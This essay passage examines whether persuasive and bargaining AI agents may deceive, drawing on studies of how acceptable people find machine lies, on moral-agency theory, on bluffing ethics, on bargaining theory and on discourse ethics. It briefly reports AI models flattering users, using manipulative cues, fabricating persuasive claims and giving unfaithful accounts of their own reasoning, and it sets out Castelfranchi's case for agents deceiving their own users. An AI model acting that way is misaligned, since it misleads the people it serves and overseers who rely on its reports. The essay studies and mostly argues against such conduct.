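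*Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) summarises a design by Cointe and others that illustrates what such a layer would do. The design extends the belief-desire-intention agents of Rao and Georgeff. The agent forms beliefs about its situation and works out which actions are possible and which are desirable. It then applies its moral rules to find the ethical ones among them. Finally, it checks which of these are right in the present circumstances and selects one. A bargaining agent could run these steps before every message, and a message that mentioned an invented bidder would fail the moral rules. Yu and colleagues point out that the design has no measure of how far an action is from being right or good. The agent can therefore veto a message but can't rank two doubtful messages by how bad they are.

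Re-ranking needs such a measure. Suppose the agent expects a gain *G* from a strategy *s* and assigns the strategy an ethical cost *C*. It could then choose the strategy with the highest value of

$$V(s) = G(s) - \lambda\, C(s)$$

where λ is the amount of gain the agent will give up to avoid one unit of ethical cost. With invented figures for the bicycle sale, the ranking might look like this:

| Strategy | Expected gain | Ethical cost | *V* if λ = 5 | *V* if λ = 20 |
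|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point out the new brakes | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Play on the buyer's fear of missing out | 135 | 1 | 130 | 115 |
| Invent a rival bidder | 160 | 5 | 135 | 60 |

When λ is 20, the agent talks about the brakes. When λ is 5, it invents the rival, and even at 20 it would do so for a large enough gain. A veto on lying removes the last row however large the gain. It makes sense to veto lies and threats and rank the remaining options. But the maker has to choose the vetoes, the costs and λ, so the agent only extends the maker's standards to situations the maker didn't foresee.

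An agent could also learn how unethical its acts are. Yu and colleagues describe "ethics shaping", in which a program that learns from rewards receives an extra reward for ethical decisions and a penalty for unethical ones, based on records of how people behaved. The method assumes that most of the recorded behaviour was ethical, which probably wouldn't hold for a collection of sales calls. *Towards Ethical Argumentative Persuasive Chatbots* instead proposes a chatbot that would show users the arguments it works with and ask how ethical they find them. This gives the people being persuaded a say, but the same openness is also meant to win their trust and make them easier to persuade.

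People can also exploit an agent's scruples. Yu and colleagues imagine an autonomous gun that will not fire on children, so a child can disable it by spraying paint over its sensors. In the shop, buyers who learn that the agent is more lenient with people who have had bad news will soon make some up.

### Trolleys, lies and appeals to guilt

An agent that reasons about acceptable persuasion needs some idea of what people accept. Guerini, Pianesi and Stock (2014), in *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?*, looked for it with three well-known moral dilemmas:

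- In the bystander case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one.
- In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very large man off a bridge into its path.
- In the catastrophe case, pushing the man stops a train that carries a dangerous virus towards a bomb. The explosion would start an epidemic that kills half the world's population.

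The researchers added a persuader who urges the person on the spot to act. In the footbridge case, that person is called Alex, and the persuader shouts to him over an intercom. The persuader is either a human stationmaster or an intelligent surveillance system, and uses one of four messages. In the plain argument, the persuader tells Alex to push the man, who will die while the five live. The appeal to positive emotion adds that Alex will become a hero. The appeal to negative emotion adds instead that he will feel guilty for the rest of his life if he doesn't save the five. The lie is that the man's weight will trigger an electronic brake and that a fall from that height can't kill him.

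The participants were 124 psychology students in northern Italy, 94 of them women. Each read about only one kind of persuader but judged all twelve combinations of dilemma and message. They knew what the persuader wanted and that one person would die, and they answered yes or no to whether it was morally acceptable to use these words. The percentages of yes answers were:

| Message | Bystander | Footbridge | Catastrophe | All three |
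|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 60 | 43 | 65 | 57 |
| Lie | 62 | 40 | 61 | 55 |
| Positive emotion | 44 | 35 | 31 | 37 |
| Negative emotion | 23 | 22 | 29 | 24 |
| All four | 47 | 35 | 46 | 43 |

In the footbridge messages, the two emotional appeals each added one sentence to the full argument, so the added sentence accounted for the loss of approval. Neither added sentence was obviously false. Participants apparently objected more to pressure on Alex's feelings than to a lie that tricked him into killing someone.

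Guerini and colleagues suspect that this has to do with liability. A liar takes all the responsibility, since Alex doesn't know what he is doing, whereas a truthful persuader leaves part of it with Alex. They use the same idea to explain why approval differed less between the dilemmas here than in studies of direct action. There, between 77% and 90% of people approved of diverting the trolley, and only 10% to 27% approved of pushing the man. Here, 60% approved of arguing plainly for diverting the trolley, and 43% approved of arguing plainly for pushing the man. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not ask participants about responsibility.

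Participants accepted 40% of the messages from one kind of persuader and 45% from the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published table doesn't identify which persuader was the machine. With roughly sixty people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of a few points. The result is evidence against a large penalty for machines, but it doesn't establish that people hold them to exactly the same standard.

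The near tie between argument and lying is also between averages, and individual people disagreed. When Guerini and colleagues looked for patterns in the answers, they found a general willingness to accept persuasion and a separate dimension with lies at one end and arguments at the other. Some people leaned towards the lies and others towards the arguments.

Stock and colleagues report a second study with 237 Americans recruited online. It largely confirmed the effects of dilemma and message, and neither age nor gender made a difference. This time the researchers also asked about machine persuasion in general, and 81% agreed that it was morally unacceptable, but that opinion did not predict how people judged the particular messages. The participants fell into three groups: 33% saw no moral value in persuasion by machines, 38% were neutral about persuasion and relatively tolerant of lies,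 and 29% were favourable to persuasion and preferred plain argument.

### What a survey can settle

Stock and colleagues call the general dislike of machine persuasion a "prejudice" that plays no part in judging real systems, but their evidence doesn't show this. People who reject machine persuasion in general may be thinking of advertising or election campaigns, while the cases they went on to judge were emergencies with lives at stake. Someone can consistently let a surveillance system shout at Alex and still oppose a world in which programs constantly try to persuade people. The finding does show that makers shouldn't use answers to the general question to predict reactions to a particular design, or use those reactions to predict the general answers.

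The participants were also onlookers, judging a lie told to Alex rather than to themselves. Nobody asked what Alex would think when he found out that he had killed a man. An agent that took the 55% as permission to lie would be relying on the consent of people it was not lying to. The figure comes from cases where the lie saves at least five lives, so it is not evidence that people would accept a lie that earns a seller 40 euros.

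Even a perfect survey would only show what people accept, and people can be wrong. A majority in favour of a lie wouldn't make it right, just as the 43% who accepted the argument for pushing the man don't settle whether Alex should push him. A maker can still use surveys to learn which messages people are likely to resent and to find objections the maker has overlooked. The strong reaction to a single sentence about guilt may be one such objection. Survey results can also undermine a defence such as "everyone expects this from a salesman".

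Acceptability is easy to confuse with effectiveness. Yu and colleagues, summarising these experiments, write that arguments and lies "work better" than emotional appeals, but the experiments did not measure whether any message changed anyone's mind. Stock and colleagues hope that systems will one day combine acceptability with effectiveness by using personality profiles to influence people in a more "morally" acceptable way (the quotation marks are theirs). Such a system might conclude that it may lie to the 38% who are tolerant of lies. But people who object less to lies in a questionnaire have not agreed to be deceived about a bicycle. Such a profile would also be just as useful to a fraudster.

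### Morality without a mind

An agent that blocks its own lie may be acting morally or only running a filter. Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that a program can be a moral agent without having a mind. The program must interact with its surroundings, be able to change its state without an outside prompt, and be able to change its operating rules through experience. Whether it meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. Someone who follows a bargaining agent's messages for a month sees it pick up new tactics, while an engineer with the complete code may see a single fixed procedure throughout.

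Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on what can be observed. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if some of them violate it. A program that invented a bidder would violate a threshold on false statements, whether or not there was malice behind it. This wouldn't make the program responsible, because Floridi and Sanders distinguish being the source of an evil from deserving blame or praise. Their remedies for a bad program are to repair, isolate or delete it.

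The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson disagreed in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). She holds that moral agency requires mental states and an intention to act that arises from the agent's freedom, and that computers have neither. But she doesn't consider them neutral tools, because designers build purposes into a system and users set it to work, so its behaviour carries the intentions of both. She therefore thinks moral judgement should consider designer, system and user together. In later work with Keith Miller, she warned that talk of independent artificial moral agents draws attention away from the people who make and deploy them. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) raises the same concern within Floridi and Sanders's framework, asking whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible.

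For persuasive agents, Floridi and Sanders offer the more practical test, while Johnson gives the better account of blame. A threshold lets a message be stopped without first finding out what the program meant by it, if anything. But people choose the threshold, and a shop could choose one that its agent never crosses. Under Johnson's account, the shop can still be blamed. A filter that blocks a lie protects the buyer whether or not it counts as a conscience, so neither position is a reason to leave out the veto.

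### The conduct documents of AI laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its Claude models and uses it to train them. The January 2026 version contains a few absolute prohibitions, but on most matters Anthropic explains its reasons and relies on the model's judgement in each situation, which is close to what Guerini and Stock had in mind. Claude should not tell even white lies, or create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. This would rule out the hotel agent's remark about the last two rooms. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it should have no hidden agenda. Anthropic adds, as a rule of thumb, that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing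 someone. These honesty rules apply to sincere statements, so Claude may still write a one-sided essay on request.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec leaves less room for moral initiative. Instructions from OpenAI, developers and users form a chain of command, and the model may not pursue goals of its own beyond them. The excluded goals include earning revenue for OpenAI and enforcing morality on the model's own initiative. The model should not steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether through psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. By default, it should not lie or mislead by omission. The rule about agendas gives buyers limited protection from a sales agent, whose agenda comes from the shop's instructions, so they depend mostly on the rules about honesty.

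Models do not always follow these documents. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering, although the Model Spec already prohibited this. OpenAI attributed the problem partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that limited flattery. In Akbulut's experiment, Google's Gemini, which neither document covers, also used some manipulative cues after being told not to deceive.

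A model trained on a conduct document also lacks the separate judging step of the older designs. Cointe's agent, for example, checks its actions against explicit moral rules, which an outsider could read. A language model uses the same network to write a message and to judge it, so a reward that makes it more likely to use a tactic may also make it more likely to judge that tactic acceptable. A maker can restore some of the separation by having a second model, which is not rewarded for sales, check each message before the customer sees it.

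### What the two agents should refuse to do

On this view, the agent selling the bicycle should refuse to invent a rival bidder even if its maker forgot to forbid it and the buyer would never find out. The view adds most in situations that the maker's rules don't cover. If the buyer mentions that he has just lost his job, the agent should stop playing on his fear of missing out, though it need not lower the price. But the agent can't work out from the conversation how much consideration a seller's agent owes a buyer.

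The therapy agent has a stronger need for its own judgement. No maker can determine in advance how many sessions will benefit a particular client, but the agent may notice that the client has given up seeing friends to make time for it. It should then suggest fewer sessions and refuse to coax him into more. An agent that has learned what is good for clients from a reward for each session will probably conclude that more sessions are justified. The maker would have to train its judgement on something else, such as clinicians' assessments of the same clients, and allow that judgement to overrule the reward.

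## The view that some deception by agents is unavoidable and justified

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi doubted that an agent can do its work without deceiving anyone, which is what a veto on false statements assumes. In *Artificial liars* (2000), he predicted that computers would deceive on purpose, sometimes for fraud or war but sometimes out of goodwill and in our own interest. In an extended abstract, *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other*, he gave examples of agents deceiving intruders, trading partners and their own users.

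Deceiving an intruder is the easiest deception to justify. Database designers had already accepted deliberately wrong answers and cover stories to protect confidential records, because a refusal can reveal a secret. Suppose a personnel system tells any manager who asks that an employee is not under investigation when that is true, but refuses to answer when the employee is under investigation. A refusal then reveals the investigation. A false "no" would hide it, but so would refusing all such questions from unauthorised people. Designers need the cover story only where a blanket refusal would stop legitimate users from working.

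Castelfranchi pointed out that we don't want an agent trading for us to bid what a good is worth to us if it could get the good for less. He concluded that ordinary bargaining has to be deceptive. He thought our own assistant should probably deceive us too when our short-term wishes conflict with our interests. He compared it to a doctor who keeps quiet about side effects so as not to discourage a patient, and to health advice that doesn't stress how a contraceptive can fail. The contraceptive example shows the danger, since people who don't know the failure rate can't decide whether to take a second precaution. Deception by the assistant is easier to justify if the user asked for it. For example, someone who is always late might tell it to report every meeting as starting ten minutes earlier than it does.

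The word "necessarily" in Castelfranchi's title is mostly a prediction about what owners will want from their agents. Showing that owners are justified in having what they want requires a further argument.

### Planning a deception

De Rosis, Carofiglio, Castelfranchi and colleagues (2003), in *Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?*, worked out how an agent could plan a deception. They challenged the usual assumption that computers and their users are sincere with each other. Their agent uses a probabilistic model of the listener's beliefs to estimate how each possible message would change them. The estimate accounts for the listener's criteria for believing something, such as how plausible the content is, how informative the source is and how safe the information is. They built a simulator called Mouth of Truth and applied it to a simplified version of Turing's imitation game, in which a questioner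 tries to work out who or what is answering.

A small calculation with invented figures shows why such a planner need not lie. The agent selling the bicycle wants the buyer to believe, falsely, that someone else is about to buy it. The buyer starts out thinking this 30% likely. If the agent claims to have another offer, the buyer reasons that he would hear this 90% of the time if there were a rival, but also 60% of the time if there weren't. By Bayes' rule, his belief rises to

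$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.6} \approx 0.39$$

The agent could instead mention, truthfully, that eleven people have looked at the listing since this morning. If the buyer thinks he would hear this 80% of the time when there is a rival buyer and 20% of the time when there isn't, his estimate of the probability that a rival exists rises to 0.63. The true remark deceives him more than the lie would, and a filter for false statements would not block it.

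An agent could also use the same model to avoid deceiving the buyer. If it predicts that a remark will leave the buyer with a false belief, it can drop the remark or correct the impression.

### The poker argument

Albert Carr defended bluffing in business in general in a 1968 *Harvard Business Review* article. According to Kirkpatrick's *A Critique of “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”* (2002), Carr held that business has the ethics of a game, particularly poker, and that the law sets its rules. By bluffing he meant conscious misstatement, exaggeration and the concealment of relevant facts. He argued that an executive who never bluffs passes up opportunities the rules allow and is at "a heavy disadvantage". Nobody thinks a poker player is dishonest for betting heavily on a weak hand, because everyone at the table knows the others may do it too.

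The comparison with poker supports less than Carr wanted. The philosopher Thomas Carson observes in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (1993) that bluffs in poker are mostly not statements. A player bluffs by raising the bet or looking pleased with a bad card. The closest equivalent in the bicycle sale is a high opening price. A made-up story about another buyer is more like telling the table that you hold four aces when you don't.

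The more serious objection is that customers never agreed to be lied to. Sherwood argues in *A Lie Is a Lie* (2021) that if they had, it should do no harm to state the agreement aloud. But a salesman who added "this may or may not be true" to every claim would no longer be telling the customer anything. He lies because he hopes the customer will believe him, and he couldn't hope for that if both had agreed to lying. Sherwood also argues that many people are trusting by default, and that expecting a lie is different from accepting it. Someone who has to live in a high-crime area because of their commute has not consented to being mugged. Even a willing negotiator can't consent for outsiders, such as the patients who pay more for medicine after a drug company overpays for its packaging machine. Sherwood sees some merit in the poker argument for tourist bazaars, where everyone expects lies and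 nobody needs the goods.

Consumers also bluff sometimes. Sherwood cites a British study by Mitchell and Chan that asked people to judge fifty kinds of consumer behaviour, including six lies. Of the six, respondents thought lying about one's finances while negotiating for a new car was the second least wrong, after lying about one's age to get a pint of beer. But people who excuse a customer's lie to a dealer may still object when a dealer lies to them.

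A defender of bluffing also need not appeal to consent. People who knowingly and freely enter a negotiation might take on the risk of being bluffed, as a footballer takes on the risk of being tackled whether or not he likes it. This argument works fairly well for two antique dealers but badly for an online shop, whose agent talks to anyone who opens the page, including a teenager buying his first bicycle and a commuter who needs one by Monday.

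### Silence, shading and false assertion

Castelfranchi and Carr both run together several ways of protecting a price. The owner of the bicycle will take 600 euros, and her agent could respond to a buyer in any of these ways:

- It declines to discuss the lowest price she would accept.
- It offers the bicycle at 780.
- It claims that she will not take less than 780.
- It claims that another buyer has offered 790.

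Silence about one's limit is the easiest form of concealment to defend. Kirkpatrick holds that neither side has to tell the other its limit, because each has a right to privacy, and Carson knows of no serious argument that withholding it is wrong. As with the personnel database, refusing to answer reveals nothing if a negotiator does it every time, which meets the objection negotiators sometimes raise that a refusal gives them away. A program can keep to such a policy better than a person, who may hesitate when the other side's guess is close.

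An offer of 780 is also honest, although it is higher than the lowest price the owner would accept. It commits her to sell at that price without asserting that she would refuse a lower one. The buyer can make a counteroffer to find out whether she would accept less.

Philosophers disagree about whether a negotiator may misstate her limit. Carson describes a seller who says $90,000 is the lowest price he will accept for his house, when he would take $80,000. Carson argues that this usually isn't a lie, because lying involves vouching for the truth of what you state, and in American society nobody expects negotiators to vouch for what they say about their limits. Sherwood notes that the model conduct rules for American lawyers contain a similar exemption. Carson still thinks the misstatement is usually wrong unless the speaker has good reason to believe that the other side is doing the same.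 Kirkpatrick is more permissive when a seller bluffs to find out a buyer's limit, and would let the buyer give any answer that protects it.

Inventing a rival buyer is harder to excuse than lying about the seller's preferences, because it is a false claim about the world. Carson encountered this tactic while he and his wife were haggling over a Mercury in a used-car showroom. A second salesman across the nearly empty room dialled a number, and the phone of the salesman serving them rang at once. Their salesman answered and greeted a "Mr. Smith", who was apparently willing to pay $3,500 for the same car.

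An agent that lies about its owner's price limit tends to end up telling other lies to support it. If it falsely tells a buyer that the owner can't go below 780, the buyer may ask why, and the agent will have to invent a reason, such as a loan she has to repay. It is simpler and safer to train the agent to make no false assertions about price.

### Can rules remove the motive to deceive?

Castelfranchi also asked whether protocols could remove the incentive to lie. In some markets they can. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a buyer's agent is bidding for a bicycle worth 800 euros to its principal. The principal's gain or loss depends on the highest bid from anyone else:

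| Agent's bid | Best rival bid 740 | Best rival bid 780 | Best rival bid 830 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | Gains 60 | No purchase | No purchase |
| 800 (the truth) | Gains 60 | Gains 20 | No purchase |
| 850 | Gains 60 | Gains 20 | Loses 30 |

Under Vickrey's rule, a truthful bid never does worse than any other bid, because the agent's bid decides only whether it wins, and someone else's bid sets the price. If the winner had to pay its own bid, a truthful bid of 800 would gain the agent nothing, and it would have to bid lower to profit. Castelfranchi's advice to hide what a good is worth is therefore right when the winner pays its own bid, but wrong under Vickrey's rule.

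The seller can still gain by cheating. If the best real rival bid is 740 and the seller's agent submits a fake bid of 790, the buyer pays 790 and gains 10 instead of 60. This is the same trick as the invented rival bidder earlier, but now the buyer can't question it. The auction needs an independent auctioneer who checks that the bidders exist.

A shop dealing with a single customer can't hold an auction. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rules can solve the problem completely for one seller and one buyer. They assumed that each side knows only its own reservation price, and that neither can be sure in advance whether a deal is possible. No set of rules then meets all four of these conditions:

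1. A sale takes place whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does, and only then.
2. Each side does best by reporting its reservation price honestly if the other does.
3. Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
4. No outsider has to put in money.

Dropping one condition can make it possible to meet the other three. For example, the buyer could pay whatever limit the seller reports, while the seller receives whatever limit the buyer reports. Neither side can improve its price by lying. But if the seller's limit is 600 euros and the buyer's is 800, the buyer pays 600, the seller receives 800, and an outsider has to supply the missing 200. Alternatively, an outsider could fix the price at 700 and let each side accept or refuse. Both can answer honestly and nobody needs a subsidy, but a seller with a limit of 600 and a buyer with a limit of 690 would miss a deal worth 90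 euros.

Ordinary bargaining also misses deals. Suppose both sides write down a price in secret, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The seller's limit is the lowest price they would accept, the buyer's is the highest they would pay, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 600 to 900 euros. In a well-known equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, a seller with a limit of 740 asks for about 768 and a buyer with a limit of 800 bids about 758, so they miss a deal worth 60 euros. They trade only when the buyer's limit is at least 75 euros above the seller's. This captures about 84% of the possible gains on average, and no trading rules can do better in this case without a subsidy.

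The theorem does not justify lying. It covers every possible set of bargaining rules, including those that permit lying, so lies cannot recover all the missed deals. The two sides in the example shaded their prices without asserting anything false. Economists have also shown that a trusted intermediary could reproduce the results of any such strategic bargaining by taking honest reports from both sides and doing the shading for them (the revelation principle). The intermediary would have to be independent, which rules out the shop's own agent. The theorem concerns hidden reservation prices, so it does not justify inventing a rival bidder or hiding a worn brake.

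### The cost to general trust

Lies can also prevent deals that honest bargaining would have reached. In Sherwood's example, Abe would pay up to 90% of the list price for a packaging machine, and Zach's firm would accept as little as 75%. Zach falsely claims that his boss allows no discount, and Abe falsely claims that he can pay no more than 70%. If they believe each other, they will see a 30-point gap where there is actually a 15-point overlap, and both may walk away.

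The philosopher Sissela Bok defended a more general presumption against lying. In the passage that Sherwood quotes, truthful statements are preferable to lies "in the absence of special considerations", so only the liar needs a reason. Bok also compared trust to air and water, as a social good that needs protecting. Sherwood illustrates the danger with the economist George Akerlof's account of used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only for an average one, so owners of good cars stop selling and the average gets worse. One lying salesman has little effect on a whole market, but a program that handles most of the market's conversations could have a large effect because its behavior is close to being the general practice.

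The philosopher Alan Strudler has replied that bluffs can help people reach a deal by signalling a high price without exposing the speaker's limit. His example, which Sherwood retells, is a taxi driver in Madrid who claimed that Strudler's luggage wouldn't fit in the car. The driver expected him to haggle, but Strudler believed him and rented a car. Sherwood reasonably counts this story against bluffing. The driver could have sent the same signal by saying that so much luggage would cost extra.

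Another reply is that agents may deceive in self-defence, because buyers lie to them as well. Castelfranchi and Tan (2002), in *The Role of Trust and Deception in Virtual Societies*, argued that agents must be able to reason about deception by the people they deal with. Sherwood objects that someone who knows a claim is false is not deceived by it, and so has little to defend against. Carson answers that even a doubtful claim can make a person panic, offer too much or show how badly they want the deal. Carson's point is fair when applied to people, but a program can ignore an unsupported claim or ask for evidence, so it has less need to lie back.

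The owner might also argue that her agent has a duty to get her the best price. Sherwood replies that an agent may do only what its principal may do. If the owner may not invent a rival bidder herself, she can't gain the right to do so by delegating the sale.

These replies don't defeat Bok's presumption against lying, though special considerations can outweigh it. Preventing the theft of medical records is a special consideration in favor of misleading the thief, but a forty-euro difference in the price of a bicycle is a weak reason to mislead someone.

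### Whether persuasive models depend on falsehood

If persuasion needed deception, the most persuasive models should owe their success to false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the political conversations in their study, mostly with an automated fact-checker that agreed well with professionals. They rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the more persuasive settings generally did worse. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 percentage points further than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. When the researchers told the newer version to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a system with every setting chosen for persuasion would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared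 with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across their conditions.

However, the false claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive. Models persuaded more when they made more checkable claims, but for a given number of claims, inaccuracy gave no detectable advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the results suggest that inaccuracy is mostly a by-product of making so many claims. That would make it carelessness more than the planned deception that De Rosis and colleagues had in mind.

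*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on this research and a companion study by Lin and others, reports that false claims persuaded people as well as true ones did. A maker who insists on accuracy may therefore give up little persuasive power. The finding also weakens the poker argument, which relies on players being on their guard, because these listeners did not discount false claims. Akbulut and colleagues later found that instructions to manipulate made no significant difference on public policy, which also suggests that deceit may add little. These conversations were all about politics, though, and a single lie about a rival bidder may matter much more in a sale.

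### What the bicycle buyer and the client may be told

The agent selling the bicycle may keep the owner's limit of 600 euros private and open at 780, but it shouldn't claim that 780 is the limit. That lie would be a small wrong or none at all between two experienced traders who both bluff. But the agent can't reliably tell a trader from a trusting teenager in a chat window, and declining to discuss limits protects the owner nearly as well. It may not invent a rival bidder for either kind of buyer. It also shouldn't mention the eleven visitors if it predicts that the buyer will take them for competing bidders, unless it tells him that nobody else has made an offer.

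Unlike an intruder or a player in a game, a therapy client comes to the agent because he thinks it is on his side, so he isn't watching for bluffs. The agent may choose when to raise discouraging statistics, and needn't raise them all in the first session. It must not falsely tell him that he is relapsing to get him to book another session. Whether it may tell him a well-meant falsehood is harder to decide. That depends largely on what he would have agreed to beforehand, and an agent rewarded for each session is badly placed to guess.

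## The view that persuasion must be sincere and open to challenge

An agent that guesses what its client would have agreed to still makes the decision for him. In *Moralische Maschinen* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Spahn gives the person being persuaded more say. He draws on discourse ethics, a theory developed by Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel, which holds that a moral rule is justified only if the people it affects could accept it in a free and equal discussion. On this view, an agent may try to change someone's mind if it is honest about what it is doing and the person can question it and get a real answer.

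### Four claims behind every message

Habermas held that anyone who tells somebody something implicitly claims that the message is understandable and true, that the speaker is sincere, and that the message is appropriate to the situation. People rarely notice these claims until someone disputes one. If the agent selling the bicycle writes that the bicycle would suit the buyer's commute, the buyer could ask what "suit" means, whether that is true on a hilly route, whether the agent tells everyone the same thing, or why it is bringing up his commute at all.

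Spahn turns the four claims into rules for designers. In one of his examples, a Honda hybrid's dashboard glows green when the driver saves fuel and blue when he accelerates hard. The driver must be able to understand the colours at a glance, although such brief signals can be misunderstood. An energy meter must show the household's real consumption, even if an exaggerated figure would probably persuade people to save more. Spahn points out that numbers are easier to check than a cartoon figure that exclaims "Super!", because it is unclear how little consumption counts as super and who decides. When a therapy agent praises a client's progress, it is similarly unclear what counts as progress and who decides.

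Sincerity requires more than avoiding false statements. Users should be able to trust that the persuasion is in their interest, and Spahn doubts that half-truths, exaggeration or steering customers towards the most expensive products are compatible with that trust. The bicycle agent's remark that eleven people have looked at the listing is true, but it is insincere if the agent chose it to make the buyer believe that there is a rival buyer.

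Appropriateness is the hardest claim to assess. A government that wants to save energy could let people choose their light bulbs, persuade them to switch, or ban the old ones, and each policy has defenders. Spahn concedes that the four claims are not enough to decide which policy is right, so he turns to another part of Habermas's theory.

### Between convincing and manipulating

Habermas distinguishes communicative from strategic reason. People who reason communicatively seek agreement based on arguments both sides can assess, while those who reason strategically look for the most effective way to get a result and treat the other person's agreement as incidental. Spahn places persuasion between the two. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* describes a common typology in bioethics that instead counts everything between reasoned argument and coercion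 as manipulation. Spahn's middle category is useful for cases like a smoker who asks an app for reminders. The reminders aren't arguments, but he could give good reasons for wanting them.

Nickel and Spahn, in *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology*, call communication symmetrical when each side can assess the other's reasons and respond to them, and either might change its mind. A road sign is asymmetrical but harmless, because it only informs. Asymmetry becomes a problem when the aim is to change behaviour, since the persuader may then be using the other person for its own ends. Nickel and Spahn therefore impose a "sincerity requirement" on designers, under which the technology must promote a value that the user accepts or would in principle accept.

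Nickel and Spahn base the requirement that persuasion be sincere and open to challenge on an account of trust. Trusting a kettle means expecting it to work, while trusting a friend also means expecting her to take one's interests into account. They argue that persuasive technology needs the second kind of trust because it advises people on how to act. A therapy agent may bring its clients back every day, exactly as its maker intended, and still not deserve this kind of trust.

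A designer can try to anticipate what users value or, as Davis proposed, involve them in the design. Nickel and Spahn instead recommend technology that adapts to its users. Otherwise the designer has to foresee every situation, and users have no good way to test whether the technology will respect their values. People test a friend by telling her what they expect and seeing whether she takes it into account. Spahn therefore wants users to be able to switch persuasive features off, ignore them, or set how often and how insistently a program reminds them.

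Spahn's longer paper, *And Lead Us (Not) into Persuasion…?* (2012), argues that persuasion should rest on prior consent, real or hypothetical, leave people as much autonomy as possible, and ideally aim to make itself unnecessary. A good stop-smoking coach meets the third guideline when the client no longer needs coaching. Hypothetical consent is the weak point, because a maker can imagine its users agreeing to almost anything.

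Jilles Smids offers a test that doesn't require a discussion. In *The voluntariness of persuasive technology* (2012), he considers whether the user acts intentionally and without external control. Technology fails the test if it uses force or credible threats, or if it influences people in ways they are unaware of and cannot control. In his thesis, *Toward a Philosophy and Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (2011), Smids argues that persuasion must leave people able to weigh the arguments, even if they rely on a quick impression instead. A buyer who picks a bicycle because the agent seemed friendly can therefore still be choosing voluntarily. But the test needs to consider how easily he could have stopped to think, because an offer that expires in sixty seconds leaves him little time to compare prices.

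Even an honest argument that is open to challenge can be wrong to make. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats rational persuasion as generally unproblematic but notes that it can cause harm. It also cites Akhlaghi's argument that people have a right to discover for themselves who they will become through a life-changing choice. An agent that argued a client into having a child might violate that right even if its reasons were good.

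### Whether a program can be sincere

One objection is that a program can't be sincere because it isn't a speaker and has no beliefs to express. Spahn agrees that we shouldn't attribute intentions to artefacts, but replies that sincerity should be judged by the intentions of the designer, the manufacturer or whoever puts the technology to use. This works well for the Honda dashboard, where engineers chose what each colour would mean, but less well for an agent that has learned its own tactics, because its makers may never have considered the particular sentences it produces.

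The reply is more convincing if it also covers the goal that makers train the agent to pursue. If a company tells clients that its therapy agent wants them to recover, but rewards the agent for every session, the company is insincere even if no employee reads the agent's messages.

Openness to challenge doesn't require a mind either, but it does require answers that reflect what produced the message. Unlike a seat-belt light, a language model can answer questions, but its explanations may be wrong. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged this in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time. Similarly, a shop's agent might say that it recommended a bicycle for its gears when the shop's profit margin had tipped the choice. The maker should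 therefore give the agent checked facts about its instructions and rewards to pass on when buyers ask, instead of leaving it to compose an explanation.

*Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) presents a persuasive agent that recognises a person's desires, infers their beliefs and develops a strategy in separate steps, so that auditors can trace its decisions. This helps the person in the chat less, because they don't see these steps. *Persuasion for Good* (2019), part of an effort to build a program that asks people to donate to a children's charity, recommends that the people such a program addresses be able to contact the human team behind it. The objection is much weaker if they can, because someone on that team can give reasons, admit a mistake and change the program.

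### Bargaining under rules that both sides could accept

The other main objection is that bargaining is strategic by nature. The bicycle's buyer and seller each want a better price for themselves, and aren't trying to agree on what the right price is. If strategic influence is wrong, most haggling seems to be wrong too.

Spahn answers that discourse ethics can permit other forms of influence, including force, when people have agreed on the rules for them through a rational process, as with legislation in democratic parliaments. A sale can likewise be strategic if it follows rules that both buyers and sellers could accept. They would probably accept silence about reservation prices, because it protects both sides equally. Buyers would have no reason to let sellers invent rival bidders, because the seller gains only what the buyer loses and honest people have to spend time checking.

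This answer also improves on the poker argument, because it depends on whether customers could accept the rules, not just on whether sellers are used to them. But in practice the shop writes its terms and the buyer clicks "accept". Consumer law is closer to the agreement Spahn has in mind, since buyers can at least vote for the people who make it.

The agent therefore doesn't have to treat everything it writes the same way. An offer to sell for 780 euros is a move in the bargaining, but if the agent says the brakes are new, it is making a claim about the bicycle and must be able to support that claim.

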